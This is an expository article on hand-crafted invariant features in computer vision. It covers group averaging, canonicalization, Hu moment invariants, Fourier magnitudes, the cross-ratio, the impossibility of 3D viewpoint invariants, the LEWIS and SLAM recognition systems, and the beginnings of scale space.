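# Hand-crafted invariance in computer vision and what it gave to learned features

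## What invariance is, and two ways to obtain it

In computer vision, a measurement is invariant if its value stays the same when the image changes in a specified way, such as when the object moves across the frame, turns, or comes closer to the camera. Measurements computed from an image are called features. From the early 1960s until neural networks took over in the 2010s, researchers mostly designed features by hand, working out in advance which quantities a shift or a rotation would leave unchanged. Networks now learn their features from examples, but the problem is the same, and several of the solutions date from the period of hand design.

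A computer stores a grey-scale image as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel. *Linear Image Filtering*, a chapter of a computer vision textbook, prints an 18-by-18 grid of these numbers for an image of a person walking in the street, though the person isn't obvious from the numbers. If the person moves one pixel to the left, the numbers all along the outline change, and if the lighting gets brighter, every number changes.

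According to the same chapter, the obvious way to compare two pictures, adding up the squared differences between corresponding pixels, is a poor guide to content. A row of six pixels with one bright dot, 0 0 1 0 0 0, illustrates the problem. The squared differences between this row and one with the dot moved a step to the right, 0 0 0 1 0 0, add up to 2, while those between the original and a completely black row add up to 1. By this measure, a dot that has moved slightly resembles the original less than an empty picture does.

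Sliding a small template across the picture and scoring the match at each position helps find a pattern wherever it appears. The chapter's example uses this method to find every letter "a" on a page of text. The method fails when the letter's rotation, size, or even font changes.

### The vocabulary

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a nuisance as anything that affects the data but carries no information about the task. Whether something is a nuisance therefore depends on the task. The angle at which a wrench lies is a nuisance for a program that sorts tools into bins, but it is essential information for a robot arm that has to pick the wrench up.

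Many nuisances come from a transformation group, a set of changes that obeys a few rules, which Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015), in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, list. Performing two of the changes in a row gives another member of the set. With three in a row, it makes no difference which neighbouring pair one combines first. Doing nothing counts as a member, and every change has another that undoes it. Rotations of a flat picture pass. Turning a solid object in front of a camera does not give a group acting on images, because the new photograph shows a side of the object that the old one never recorded, and no operation on the old pixels can supply it. (Strictly, even shifts fail on a real photograph, since part of the scene leaves the frame. The usual mathematical fix is to let whatever leaves on the right come back in on the left.)

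Write x for an image, T for a transformation from the group, and F for a feature.

- F is invariant if F(Tx) = F(x) for every T.
- F is equivariant if F(Tx) follows from F(x) by a known rule that depends only on T. When the figure moves three pixels to the right, the position of its brightest point moves three pixels to the right as well.
- F is selective if F(x) = F(y) happens only when y is a transformed copy of x. Selectivity is thus the ability to tell different patterns apart.

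Anselmi and colleagues also calculate how much invariance could help in a simple case, where an object fills a window k pixels wide somewhere in an otherwise blank image p pixels wide. A linear learner, which only weights the pixels and adds them up, needs (p/k)² times fewer training examples if the object is centred first. For a 20-pixel object in a 100-pixel image, that is a factor of 25.

### Convolution, gradient, descriptor

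Most of the features in this history begin with a convolution, which combines an image with a kernel, a short list of weights. At each pixel, the computer multiplies the pixel and its neighbours by the weights and adds the results. *Linear Image Filtering* has an example in which the output is three times the left neighbour, plus twice the pixel itself, plus the right neighbour. Applied to the dot 0 0 1 0 0 0, this gives 0 1 2 3 0 0. If the dot moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0 0 1 2 3 0, which is the same pattern moved one pixel to the right. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a convolution is equivariant to shifts, but it is not invariant to them. Another step is needed to turn equivariance into invariance.

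The most important kernel here subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it. The row 1 1 2 2 0 then becomes 0, 1, 0, −2. These differences are zero where the brightness is flat and nonzero where it changes. Adding 5 to every pixel leaves them unchanged, so they are invariant to a uniform change in brightness. However, they don't preserve the average brightness. *Image Derivatives*, from the same textbook, uses this row to show that one can rebuild everything else in the original from its differences.

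In two dimensions, the left-right and up-down differences together make the image gradient, a pair of numbers at every pixel. The pair can be drawn as an arrow that points towards the fastest increase in brightness and is longer where the change is steeper. If the image rotates, the arrows rotate with it. A descriptor is a longer list of numbers that summarises a whole image or the patch around one point in it. SIFT, the best-known descriptor of the hand-crafted era, starts from these arrows.

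### Averaging over the group

Two general ways of obtaining invariance were described before computer vision became a field. In *How We Know Universals*, Pitts and McCulloch (1947) asked how a brain might recognise a chord at any pitch or a square at any size, and proposed two kinds of nerve circuit that could do this.

One kind averages. Take any measurement f at all, apply it to every transformed copy of the input x, and average the results. If the group G has N members,

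a = (1/N) · Σ f(Tx), with the sum running over every T in G.

To show that a is invariant, suppose the input is Sx instead of x, where S is any member of the group. The sum then runs over f(TSx). As T goes through the whole group, so does TS, reaching each member exactly once because S can be undone. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order, so its value is the same.

A ring of four cells illustrates the formula and its weakness. The group consists of the four shifts around the ring, with the last cell wrapping round to the front. The pattern 1100 has the copies 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001. The pattern 1010 has two distinct copies, 1010 and 0101, each of which appears twice. Let f be the value of the first cell. For 1100 the four values are 1, 0, 0, 1, which average to 1/2. For 1010 they are 1, 0, 1, 0, which also average to 1/2. The average is invariant to shifts, but it cannot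 distinguish the two patterns.

Choosing a different cell would not help, and neither would any weighted sum of cells. Over the four shifts every cell visits every position once, so a weighted sum always averages out to the mean brightness times a constant. The measurement has to combine cells in some other way before the averaging. Let f be the product of the first two cells. For 1100 the values are 1, 0, 0, 0, with average 1/4. For 1010 they are all 0. On patterns of zeros and ones, these two averages together are enough to separate everything the ring can hold:

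| Pattern, in any shift | Average of first cell | Average of first × second |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1100 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1110 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 1111 | 1 | 1 |

With shades of grey, these two measurements are no longer enough. The pattern (3, 2, 1, 0) and its mirror image (0, 1, 2, 3) are not shifts of each other, yet both have a mean of 1.5 and an average neighbour product of 2. A third measurement, such as the average of each cell squared times the next cell, tells them apart (5.5 against 3.5). Pitts and McCulloch expected that identifying a figure completely would take a whole family of measurements, in general with as many dimensions as the original picture. Anselmi and colleagues later proved that a suitable family always exists for compact groups, such as the rotations. Their measurements compare the image with a template and apply a nonlinear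 function to the result before averaging, which is close to what convolutional networks do when they pool.

Averaging also takes a lot of computation. Pitts and McCulloch's direct design needs a separate sheet of neurons for every transformation, with separate machinery on each sheet for every measurement, and they thought this required implausibly many cells. They proposed showing the transformed copies one after another on a single sheet, which needs fewer neurons but more time, and guessed that the brain's alpha rhythm drove the scan. The mathematics of averaging does not depend on this account of the brain, which Arbib, in *A Note on How We Know Universals*, writes does not seem to have been confirmed, although it did contribute ideas about feature detectors to neurophysiology.

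### Reducing to a standard form

The other circuit moves the input instead of averaging over it. Pitts and McCulloch proposed that the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, computes the offset of the centre of gravity of the brightness in view from the point of gaze, and drives the eye muscles in proportion to that offset. The eye turns towards the centre of gravity and stops when the offset is zero. A square anywhere in the field ends up in the middle, and the rest of the brain then receives the same picture wherever the square began.

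They generalised this to any group. Their method takes one copy of the figure as the standard and computes a few numbers that locate the present input among the copies. The errors are the differences between these numbers and the standard's. The method applies whatever transformation reduces the errors, and repeats until they vanish. The numbers have to be equivariant, because an invariant quantity would be the same in every position and could not be used to determine which way to turn the eye.

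The advantage of a standard form over an average is that only one copy of the input needs processing, and that copy keeps all its detail. A standard form is also automatically selective, since two images that share it must both be transformed copies of it, and so of each other.

Shifting the input to a standard position can be unstable. On the ring, take the rule "put the largest cell first". It leaves the pattern (0.50, 0.49, 0, 0) unchanged. Suppose a little noise turns the input into (0.49, 0.50, 0, 0). The second cell is now the largest, so the ring shifts by one step and the result is (0.50, 0, 0, 0.49). Two cells of the input changed by 0.01, but two cells of the output changed by 0.49. The averages barely change. The third measurement above goes from 0.0306 to 0.0300, and the other two stay the same.

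No better rule exists for the ring. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved a theorem that covers this case in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* ("canonicalization" is the current name for reduction to a standard form). If a rule picks some of the transformed copies and weights them equally, it avoids introducing jumps only if it picks all of them, which is averaging again. They also found that a set of labelled points in the plane has no continuous standard form under rotation.

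Some standard forms do change only slightly when the input changes slightly. Dym and colleagues list two examples, centring a set of points, which removes shifts on a plane without wrap-around, and sorting a list of numbers. As a compromise, they also describe averaging over a few candidate copies, with weights that fade to zero before a candidate becomes ambiguous. On the ring, one could put each cell first in turn and weight the result by that cell's share of the total brightness. The swap from 0.50 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.50 would then change the weights by about one percentage point.

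Dym and colleagues ran a small test of how much the jumps reduce accuracy in practice. They turned images of handwritten digits into sets of 100 points listed in random order, so that the order was the nuisance, and trained a small network to name the digit. With no invariance, the network got 25.5% right. Averaging over all orderings of 100 points is infeasible, so they averaged over 25 random ones, which gave 22.6%. Sorting the points from left to right, a standard form with jumps, gave 85.6%, and the best weighted compromise gave 88.7%. The jumps therefore lowered accuracy by about three points, while approximating the full average with random orderings lowered it by more than sixty.

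Theoretical results broadly agree. *When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. At best, the limit for a standard form is as good as the limit for averaging, and well-behaved cases such as centring achieve this. At worst, it is no better than the limit for a model with no invariance. The paper acknowledges that these limits may not be tight, so the actual gaps may be smaller.

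Standard forms are still used for image classifiers. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes searching through transformed copies of a picture for the one that looks least unusual, but acknowledges that the most typical pose need not be the correct one. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) raises the ring's problem again for an earlier scheme, in which a large pretrained model scores the candidates. A small change in the input may abruptly switch the chosen view.

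### The constant feature

A constant feature, such as F(x) = 7 for every image x, avoids all the difficulties above. It is invariant to shifts, rotations, changes of size and changes of lighting. It is continuous, requires no computation, and works for transformations that do not form a group. But it also has the same value for every picture, so it cannot tell them apart. Anselmi and colleagues give the constant function as the trivial case of an invariant representation, and they add selectivity as a second requirement to rule it out. A test that recorded only how little a feature changes when the image rotates would rank the constant feature first, so any score for invariance needs a score for selectivity beside it.

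## Numbers that do not change: moments, Fourier transforms and geometric invariants

One way to make a feature invariant is to find a formula whose value the transformation does not change. Hu (1962), in *Visual Pattern Recognition by Moment Invariants*, derived a set of such formulas for flat patterns. They start from moments, which in mechanics describe how a body's mass spreads out from its centre, and treat brightness as mass.

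### From moments to invariants

A moment of an image is the sum, over all pixels, of the brightness multiplied by a power of the horizontal coordinate x and a power of the vertical coordinate y. It is written as m with the two powers as subscripts, so m₀₀ is the total brightness, which for a white shape on a black background is its area. Similarly, m₁₀ weights each pixel by x, m₂₀ by x², and m₁₁ by xy. Hu proved that the infinite set of moments completely determines a pattern of finite extent. Information is lost only when one stops after a few moments or combines them into invariants.

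Dividing m₁₀ and m₀₁ by m₀₀ gives the centre of gravity. The moments around that point, written μ, do not change when the pattern is translated, because the centre moves with it. Hu centres the pattern by changing coordinates, whereas Pitts and McCulloch, whom Hu cites, had left the centring to the eye muscles.

Size takes a division. If a pattern grows by a factor s in both directions, its area grows by s². The moment μ₂₀ grows by s⁴, with one s² coming from the larger area and another from x². The square of the area also grows by s⁴, so n₂₀ = μ₂₀/μ₀₀² stays the same, and so do n₁₁ and n₀₂. (Third-order moments, such as μ₃₀, grow by s⁵, so for them the divisor is the area to the power 2.5.)

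Rotation is harder, since it mixes the moments with one another. One combination is easy to guess. The sum n₂₀ + n₀₂ depends only on x² + y², the squared distance of each pixel from the centre, and turning a pattern about its centre leaves those distances alone. For what remains, turning the axes through an angle θ gives

new (n₂₀ − n₀₂) = (n₂₀ − n₀₂) cos 2θ + 2n₁₁ sin 2θ

new 2n₁₁ = 2n₁₁ cos 2θ − (n₂₀ − n₀₂) sin 2θ

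These formulas describe an arrow with components n₂₀ − n₀₂ and 2n₁₁ turning through twice the angle θ. Turning an arrow does not change its length, so the squared length, (n₂₀ − n₀₂)² + 4n₁₁², is also invariant. Hu calls the sum "spread" and the length of the arrow "slenderness".

For a solid rectangle of width w and height h, μ₂₀ is w³h/12. A rectangle 2 wide and 1 high has μ₂₀ = 0.667, and dividing by the squared area, 4, gives n₂₀ = 0.167.

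| Shape | n₂₀ | n₀₂ | n₁₁ | Spread | Slenderness, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 1 rectangle, lying flat | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.0156 |
| Same rectangle at 45 degrees | 0.104 | 0.104 | ±0.0625 | 0.208 | 0.0156 |
| Square | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |

Hu then added invariants built from third-order moments, for a total of seven. One of them changes sign when the shape is mirrored, so it can tell left-handed shapes from right-handed ones. According to Fisher's *2D Binary Image Moment Invariants*, Flusser, Suk and Zitová later found that one of Hu's seven was redundant and proposed an independent set of six. All of the six except the spread have a third-order moment as a factor, so they are zero for any shape that looks the same after a half-turn, such as a rectangle. Two such shapes with equal spread therefore get identical values for all six, even if one is much more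 slender than the other, though Hu's seven would still distinguish them.

### Twenty-six letters

Hu tested only the spread and the slenderness on an LGP-30, an early desk-sized computer. The program read a pattern on a 16-by-16 grid with five brightness levels and stored its two numbers as a point in the plane, with a name that Hu typed in. For a new pattern, it found the nearest stored point. If that point was too far away, the computer typed "I do not know" and waited for a name.

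One stored example was enough to recognise an exact shifted, turned or resized copy of a pattern on the grid. The harder test used the 26 capital letters of a lettering stencil, which all gave different points. But when Hu traced a letter again from the same stencil and it fell differently on the grid, its point moved by as much as about 0.5 in the few cases tried. In Hu's table, B and R are only 0.23 apart, and E and F 0.26, so some letters overlap.

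The algebra is exact for a continuous pattern but not for one sampled on a coarse grid. When a letter turns by ten degrees, it covers different cells by different amounts, and the moments change as a result. Hu proposed using a finer grid, of 32 by 32 or 50 by 50 cells, and adding four more invariants from the third-order moments. The extra invariants would also help separate M and W, whose existing invariants were close even though the stencil gave the letters quite different shapes.

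### Principal axes

Hu also described a way to reduce a pattern to a standard form. One looks for the angle at which μ₁₁ becomes zero, from the equation tan 2θ = 2μ₁₁/(μ₂₀ − μ₀₂), and measures all the other moments along axes at that angle. For a rectangle, these principal axes run along its length and its width. The equation has four solutions, a quarter turn apart, and Hu picked one by requiring that μ₂₀ be larger than μ₀₂ and that μ₃₀ be positive. After that, every higher moment is usable as it stands, with no need to search for invariant combinations. (Allowing only angles below 45 degrees gives up part of the invariance, but lets the method tell a 6 from a 9.)

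The method fails on a square, where μ₁₁ = 0 and μ₂₀ = μ₀₂, because the right-hand side of the equation becomes zero divided by zero. The arrow from the rotation formulas shows why, since it turns through twice the angle of the shape. A three-bladed propeller looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees, so its arrow must be unchanged by a turn of 240 degrees, which is possible only if its length is zero. The same argument applies to every rotational symmetry except the half-turn, which takes the arrow through a full circle. A disc has no orientation to find, but for the propeller Hu took the angle from the third-order moments, some of which turn through three times the angle and so return to their starting point after 120 degrees.

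Near-symmetry probably does more damage than exact symmetry, because it is so common. If a little noise changes a patterned tile from 1.01 wide and 1.00 high to 1.00 wide and 1.01 high, its long axis jumps from horizontal to vertical and the standard form turns the pattern by 90 degrees, the same kind of jump as on the ring of four cells. The spread and slenderness of the tile's outline do not jump.

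### Zernike moments and affine moments

The arrow is easier to handle as a complex number. A rotation then multiplies it by a factor of size 1, so its absolute value is invariant. Zernike moments have this property by construction. They use Zernike polynomials as weights instead of powers of x and y. These polynomials are functions on a disc that came out of optics research in the 1930s, and each repeats a whole number of times around the circle. *Rethinking Deep Learning with Invariance*, a recent tutorial, explains that rotating the image multiplies each moment by a phase factor, which taking the absolute value removes. This is much simpler than Hu's third-order formulas, but separate absolute values no longer record how the components were turned relative to one another.

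Affine moments extend the idea to stretching and shearing, which is roughly what happens to the image of a distant flat object when it tilts away from the camera. Hu derived these as well. The simplest is (μ₂₀μ₀₂ − μ₁₁²)/μ₀₀⁴. It equals 1/144, or 0.0069, for both the square and the 2 by 1 rectangle, because a rectangle is a stretched square and stretching doesn't change the value. It is 0.0063 for every ellipse, including a disc, and 0.0093 for every triangle. It can therefore be used to distinguish triangles from rectangles, but not to sort rectangles by shape.

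### The Fourier route

The Fourier transform provides another way to remove position. It rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Shifting the image changes only the phases, so the magnitudes are invariant to shifts, provided that the image wraps round at its edges.

On the ring of four cells, the pattern 1100 and its shifted copy 0110 both have Fourier magnitudes 2, 1.41, 0 and 1.41. The pattern 1010 has magnitudes 2, 0, 2 and 0, so the magnitudes distinguish it from the first two. But (3, 2, 1, 0) and its mirror image (0, 1, 2, 3) both give 6, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. Similarly, in two dimensions, a photograph has the same magnitudes when rotated by 180 degrees. The squared magnitudes on the ring carry the same information as the averages, over all shifts, of each cell multiplied by itself or by the cell one, two or three places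 further on. Taking Fourier magnitudes is therefore a form of averaging over the group that uses only products of two cells. Separating (3, 2, 1, 0) from its mirror image requires products of three.

Handling rotation and size takes a further step. When an image turns, its pattern of Fourier magnitudes turns by the same angle, and when an image doubles in size, the pattern shrinks to half its size. On a log-polar grid, the angle runs along one axis and the logarithm of the distance from the centre along the other. A turn of 30 degrees then adds 30 degrees to every angle, and a doubling in size subtracts log 2 from every log-distance. Both changes are now shifts, so taking a second Fourier transform and again keeping only the magnitudes removes them. Enlargement also multiplies all the magnitudes by a constant, which can be divided out. The full procedure is called the Fourier–Mellin transform.

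Engineers have also used the log-polar grid to measure the transformation between two pictures instead of discarding it. Reddy and Chatterji (1996), in *An FFT-based technique for translation, rotation, and scale-invariant image registration*, extended phase correlation, a standard way to find the shift between two images, to rotation and scaling. *A Non Cartesian FFT Approach to Image Alignment* describes the procedure in two steps. The first compares the Fourier magnitudes, which do not depend on the object's position, on the log-polar grid to find the angle and the change of size. The second undoes both, because the search for the shift does not tolerate a difference in angle or size, and then compares the pictures themselves to find the remaining shift. The method works best for moderate changes, since large ones push much of the picture out of the frame.

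Discarding the phase removes nearly everything a person would recognise in most pictures. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) described how keeping an image's magnitudes but setting every phase to zero produces a small bright spot on a dark background, with no resemblance to the original, because all the waves crest at the same point and add up there. If the phases are kept and the magnitudes made equal, the result looks like a noisy picture of the original's edges. Oppenheim and Lim (1981) add in *The Importance of Phase in Signals* that, under suitable conditions, a signal of finite length can be reconstructed from its phase alone, except for its overall strength.

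A common demonstration combines the Fourier magnitudes of one picture with the phases of another. *Amplitude swapping*, the documentation of a program that does this, notes that the result generally resembles the picture that supplied the phases. Textures can be an exception, because a regular weave may have most of its strength in a few waves. The magnitudes are therefore a poor basis for recognising a face, though they may work well for recognising a cloth.

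### A second object in the picture

Every pixel in the image contributes to every moment and every Fourier magnitude, which is a weakness of both methods. Adding a white unit square beside the earlier 2 by 1 rectangle, centred 3 units from the rectangle's centre along its long axis, raises the total area to 3 and moves the common centre of gravity 1 unit towards the square. The two shapes do not touch. About the new centre, μ₂₀ is 6.75 and μ₀₂ is 0.25, so the spread rises from 0.208 to 7/9, or 0.778, even though the rectangle itself has not changed.

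Hiding part of an object is just as bad. If something covers half of the rectangle and leaves a unit square visible, the spread is 0.167 and the slenderness is 0, the same values as for a square. Higher moments would not help, because the visible region is a square.

The formulas therefore need an object that has already been separated from its background. Fisher defines moment invariants for connected regions in a black-and-white image, where this separation is already done. Assuming so is reasonable for printed characters or parts on a light table. In a street scene, finding an object's outline is often harder than naming the object, and invariant features cannot correct a wrong outline.

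### The cross-ratio

All the changes so far, apart from the tilting that affine moments allow for, happen within the picture plane. If the camera moves to one side of a flat object, perspective also shrinks the far end more than the near end. *Planar Object Recognition using Projective Shape Representation* (Rothwell, Zisserman and colleagues, 1995) explains that a projective transformation relates any two views of the same flat object. Projective transformations form a group, and each has eight adjustable numbers, which four pairs of matching points are enough to determine.

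Projective transformations preserve neither lengths nor ratios of lengths. Take four points on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and suppose the camera sends position x to x/(1 + x). The images lie at 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The equal gaps have become 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. What does survive is a ratio of ratios, the cross-ratio. For points A, B, C and D it is

(AC × BD) / (BC × AD)

In the original, this is (2 × 2)/(1 × 3) = 4/3. In the image, it is (2/3 × 1/4)/(1/6 × 3/4), which is also 4/3.

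This map divides the distance between two points p and q by (1 + p)(1 + q). Each of the four points appears once in the numerator of the cross-ratio and once in the denominator, so its factor cancels and the cross-ratio does not change. Other perspective views of a line introduce different factors, which cancel in the same way.

The cross-ratio is sensitive to measurement error, though. At 100 pixels to the unit, the four points lie at 0, 50, 66.7 and 75 pixels. An error of one pixel in the third point changes the cross-ratio from 1.33 to 1.28. Four points are the fewest that give any invariant, so there is no extra measurement to average out the error. Mundy, a leading figure in the field, makes the same criticism of geometric invariants in general in his history, *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era*.

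### Solid objects have no such number

Flat objects were a promising start, and by the late 1980s several groups were looking for a similar number for solid ones. They wanted a function that takes a single photograph of any arrangement of points in space and returns a value that depends on the arrangement but not on the viewpoint. No useful function of this kind exists, and Moses and Ullman give a one-paragraph proof in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes*.

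Let object a have points a₁, a₂, a₃ and object b have points b₁, b₂, b₃, and let F be a function that has the same value for every view of any one object. Change a into b one point at a time:

a₁a₂a₃ → b₁a₂a₃ → b₁b₂a₃ → b₁b₂b₃

Neighbours in this chain differ in a single point. Viewed along the straight line through a₁ and b₁, the first two objects produce the same picture, because a₁ and b₁ fall on the same spot and the other points are identical. F therefore has the same value for both objects in that view, and since F does not depend on viewpoint, it has that value in every other view of them too. The same argument applies to each later pair, so F(a) = F(b). It also works for any number of points. If the objects have different numbers of points, one can add a link to the chain in which two points line up and look like one. F is therefore constant.

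This proof assumes a camera so far away that the lines of sight are parallel. Burns, Weiss and Riseman (1993), in *View variation of point-set and line-segment features*, reached the same conclusion for any number of points, under both this assumption and true perspective. Moses and Ullman extended their own result to grey-scale images under changing light.

Moses and Ullman also considered functions that are not perfectly invariant. Suppose that F may go wrong from some viewing directions for each object, and that similar objects go wrong from similar directions. If the bad directions make up less than about 14% of the total, F must still be constant everywhere else. Letting the value drift a little as the viewpoint changes does not help either. If the range of values for one object never overlaps with the range for another, replacing each range with a single number gives an exact invariant,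 which the proof has ruled out. If the ranges do overlap, F cannot tell the two objects apart in some pictures.

The argument depends on the assumption that F works for any object. The chain from a to b passes through hybrids that may not resemble any real object, and F has to handle them correctly too. If F only has to work for a special class of objects, the hybrids may fall outside that class, and the argument then fails.

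Mirror-symmetric objects are such a class. The lines that join each point to its mirror image are all parallel, so a distant camera shortens them all by the same factor, and the ratios of their lengths are the same in every view. Moses and Ullman also proved that every invariant of this class depends only on these ratios, so no invariant can distinguish two symmetric objects that share them, whatever their other differences. They found that the only invariant is again a constant for another natural class, the objects within some distance of a typical example, which is one way to describe faces. This is because the hybrids, made of points from two similar objects, stay inside the class.

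Many readers took the theorem to mean more than it does. *Extracting Projective Structure from Single Perspective Views of 3D Point Sets* criticizes this misreading and derives invariants for the corners of polyhedra and for objects with a two-sided symmetry. Each invariant was a separate discovery, and nobody could tell in advance whether one existed for a new class of objects. *When Is It Possible to Identify 3D Objects from Single Images* later introduced a method for deciding this.

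### LEWIS

The most thorough test of the idea on real photographs used flat objects, to which the theorem does not apply. Rothwell and colleagues built a system called LEWIS that recognised spanners, brackets and similar items lying among other things on a table. It traced edges in the image and fitted straight lines and ellipses to them. It computed invariants from groups of these lines and ellipses, and used the values to look up candidate objects in a library. For each candidate, it worked out the projective transformation, drew the stored object's outline onto the image, and measured how much of the outline coincided with edges.

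Five lines in a plane have two projective invariants. For the outline of one bracket, Rothwell and colleagues measured 0.840 and 1.236 on the object itself, and 0.843 and 1.234 in a photograph with strong perspective. A ratio of areas they computed for comparison, which is invariant to stretching and shearing but not to perspective, fell from 0.739 to 0.623.

Curved outlines have no convenient lines, so LEWIS converted them to a standard form. A straight edge laid across a notch in the outline, such as the jaw of a spanner, touches the outline at two points. From each of these, another line can be drawn that just touches the inside of the notch, which gives two more points. All four can be found in any view of the notch. LEWIS mapped them to the corners of a square and transformed the rest of the curve in the same way. Three photographs of a spanner from very different angles gave almost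 the same curve. Because each notch is described separately, covering one end of the spanner does not affect the notches at the other end. LEWIS could therefore recognise partly hidden objects, which Hu's moments could not.

Across fifty scenes, each with one library object partly hidden among unknown ones, the index cut the number of possible matches to check from about 70,000 per image to fewer than 60. Of those, 15.8% were for the right object. Without the index, every group of features in an image, more than 2,000 on average, would have had to be compared with all 33 objects in the library.

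The hard part was forming the groups. An image of this kind has around a hundred straight lines, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five of them. Almost all mix lines from different objects and give meaningless values. LEWIS avoided the search by taking only lines that followed one another along an unbroken edge, which reduced the number of groups to roughly the number of lines. But edges break in shadow, where the object is as bright as the table behind it, and where something covers it. Rothwell and colleagues acknowledged that groups formed this way cannot be recovered when the edge has such a gap.

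LEWIS also made false matches. It found a spanner in the wrong orientation because texture in the image happened to coincide with 52.1% of its outline, and it matched another object to a glint on a pair of scissors. In one crowded scene it reported six objects, of which four were there. These errors arose partly because LEWIS ignored everything inside an object's outline, and partly because it allowed too much invariance. The projective group contains transformations that no real camera could produce, and Rothwell and colleagues point out that many outlines are the same shape up to a projective transformation. They proposed to narrow the possibilities by using knowledge of the camera, which the invariants had been designed to make unnecessary.

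### MORSE against SLAM

MORSE, the successor to LEWIS, was designed to recognise solid objects from classes that do have invariants. One such class is surfaces of revolution, which are shapes symmetric about an axis, such as vases and lampshades. MORSE recovered the object's axis and computed invariants from the notches in its outline. Mundy writes that by 1995 it was possible to recognise about half a dozen solid objects reliably in somewhat cluttered scenes.

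By then a rival approach that used no invariants was attracting attention. Shree Nayar's group developed SLAM, the Software Library for Appearance Matching (unrelated to the robot-mapping method of the same name). The user photographed an object from many viewpoints and under many lights. SLAM treated each photograph as a long list of pixel values, found the few directions in which these lists varied most, and kept only each photograph's position along those directions. It then identified the object in a new image by finding the nearest stored photograph, and estimated how the object was turned. It did not need to detect edges, group lines or model the object's shape.

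Researchers on the geometric side suspected that SLAM would fail as soon as something covered part of the object, since, like Hu's moments, it used every pixel at once. Mundy, Liu and colleagues, including Nayar, tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Appearance and Geometric Model Based Recognition* (1996). They placed an unknown object in front of one flat object and one surface of revolution, over a range of viewpoints, and gave the images to both systems. Mundy's retrospective, which mentions only the surfaces of revolution, calls the lack of a clear winner very surprising. Both systems coped with a limited amount of covering but did badly when much of the object was hidden.

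The test used only two objects, too few to rank the methods. But it weakened the main argument for the geometric method, which was that it would do better when part of the object was hidden. Mundy could only guess why SLAM held up so well. Discarding the minor directions of variation may also have discarded much of the disturbance.

### Why the programme ended

In *3D Object Modeling and Recognition Using Local Affine-Invariant Image Descriptors*, Rothganger, Lazebnik and colleagues give the theorem as the main reason invariants fell out of favour. Mundy puts more weight on the difficulty of extracting lines and outlines from images. Several researchers had proved the theorem by about 1990, but work on invariants continued with enthusiasm for years because enough kinds of object seemed to escape it. According to Mundy, progress stopped because extraction methods had hardly improved since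 the early 1980s. They missed some lines and located others imprecisely, and adding new invariants fixed neither problem. Meanwhile, SLAM could learn any object automatically from a set of pictures.

The results from LEWIS favour Mundy's explanation. The mathematics for flat objects was complete, but the system still had trouble with broken edges and accidental matches. Even if a general invariant for solid objects had existed, it would have needed lines from the same edge detector. The theorem does explain why the approach could not extend to every kind of object, and it meant that each class needed new mathematics.

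Mundy also thinks the researchers made a mistake with flat objects: they could have estimated the projective transformation from all the features in the image together, and then undone it. Errors in single points would have averaged out, and every coordinate on the object could then have served as an invariant. According to Mundy, nobody tried this because it was "bad form" for an invariance researcher to want to know the transformation.

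In the programme's defence, its positive results still stand. Symmetric objects, polyhedra and surfaces of revolution do have invariants, and they make up a large share of manufactured objects. The theorem concerns single pictures, so it does not apply to two or more views of an object. Rothganger and colleagues found another exception that covers far more. A small enough piece of a smooth surface is nearly flat, and flat things have invariants. They therefore described a teddy bear or a toy truck as a collection of small patches, each with its own invariant description, and recorded separately how the patches fit together in space. Covering half of the object then leaves the patches on the other half unchanged, a benefit that Schmid and Mohr had already obtained from local measurements in the 1990s. Each patch has to be small compared with the curves of the surface, and it has to cover the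 same piece of the object in each picture, even when the camera has moved closer. In the experiments of Rothganger and colleagues, the apparent size of an object never varied by more than a factor of five.

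## Finding the size of an image structure: scale space

A window of fixed size covers less of an object when the camera moves closer. Suppose a program describes the 20-by-20-pixel square around a point, and in one photograph the face of a church clock fits exactly inside that square. If the photographer halves the distance, the clock face becomes 40 pixels wide, and the square contains only the middle of it. The two descriptions differ because they cover different areas of the clock, and making them invariant to rotation or lighting would not correct this.

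A fixed window also affects which points a program picks. The widely used Harris corner detector finds places where the brightness changes strongly in every direction over one fixed distance. Lowe (2004) states in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* that this makes it a poor basis for matching images of different sizes. Lindeberg (1998) demonstrated the same bias in a blob detector in *Feature Detection with Automatic Scale Selection*, using a pattern of bumps that get smaller with distance. Among the 50 strongest responses, a narrow filter favoured the small bumps and a wide filter favoured the large ones.

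Dividing by the object's area, as Hu did, does not help in a cluttered scene, where a program needs to measure size before it has found any object's boundaries.

### Keeping every amount of blur

*Scale-Space Filtering* (Witkin, 1983) starts from one-dimensional signals, such as the brightness along a single row of pixels. Finding the meaningful peaks and dips in a signal usually requires smoothing it first, and each amount of smoothing gives a different set. Witkin argued that there is rarely a sound basis for choosing one amount, because the processes that produce a signal act at many sizes, none more important than the rest. He therefore kept the results from all amounts of smoothing.

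The smoothing is a convolution with a Gaussian kernel, whose weights follow the bell curve exp(−x²/2σ²), scaled to add up to 1. The width σ, in pixels, sets the amount of blur, and t = σ². The scale space of the signal is the family of all its versions with increasing blur, starting with the original.

Witkin followed the inflection points, where the curve changes from bending one way to bending the other. As the blur grows, these points drift, meet in pairs and disappear, tracing arches on a chart of position against blur. Because blur shifts features, Witkin used the top of an arch to decide that a feature exists and the foot to determine its position. Features that survived over a wide range of blur also tended to be the ones people notice first, although the evidence for this was a comparison by eye on a few signals.

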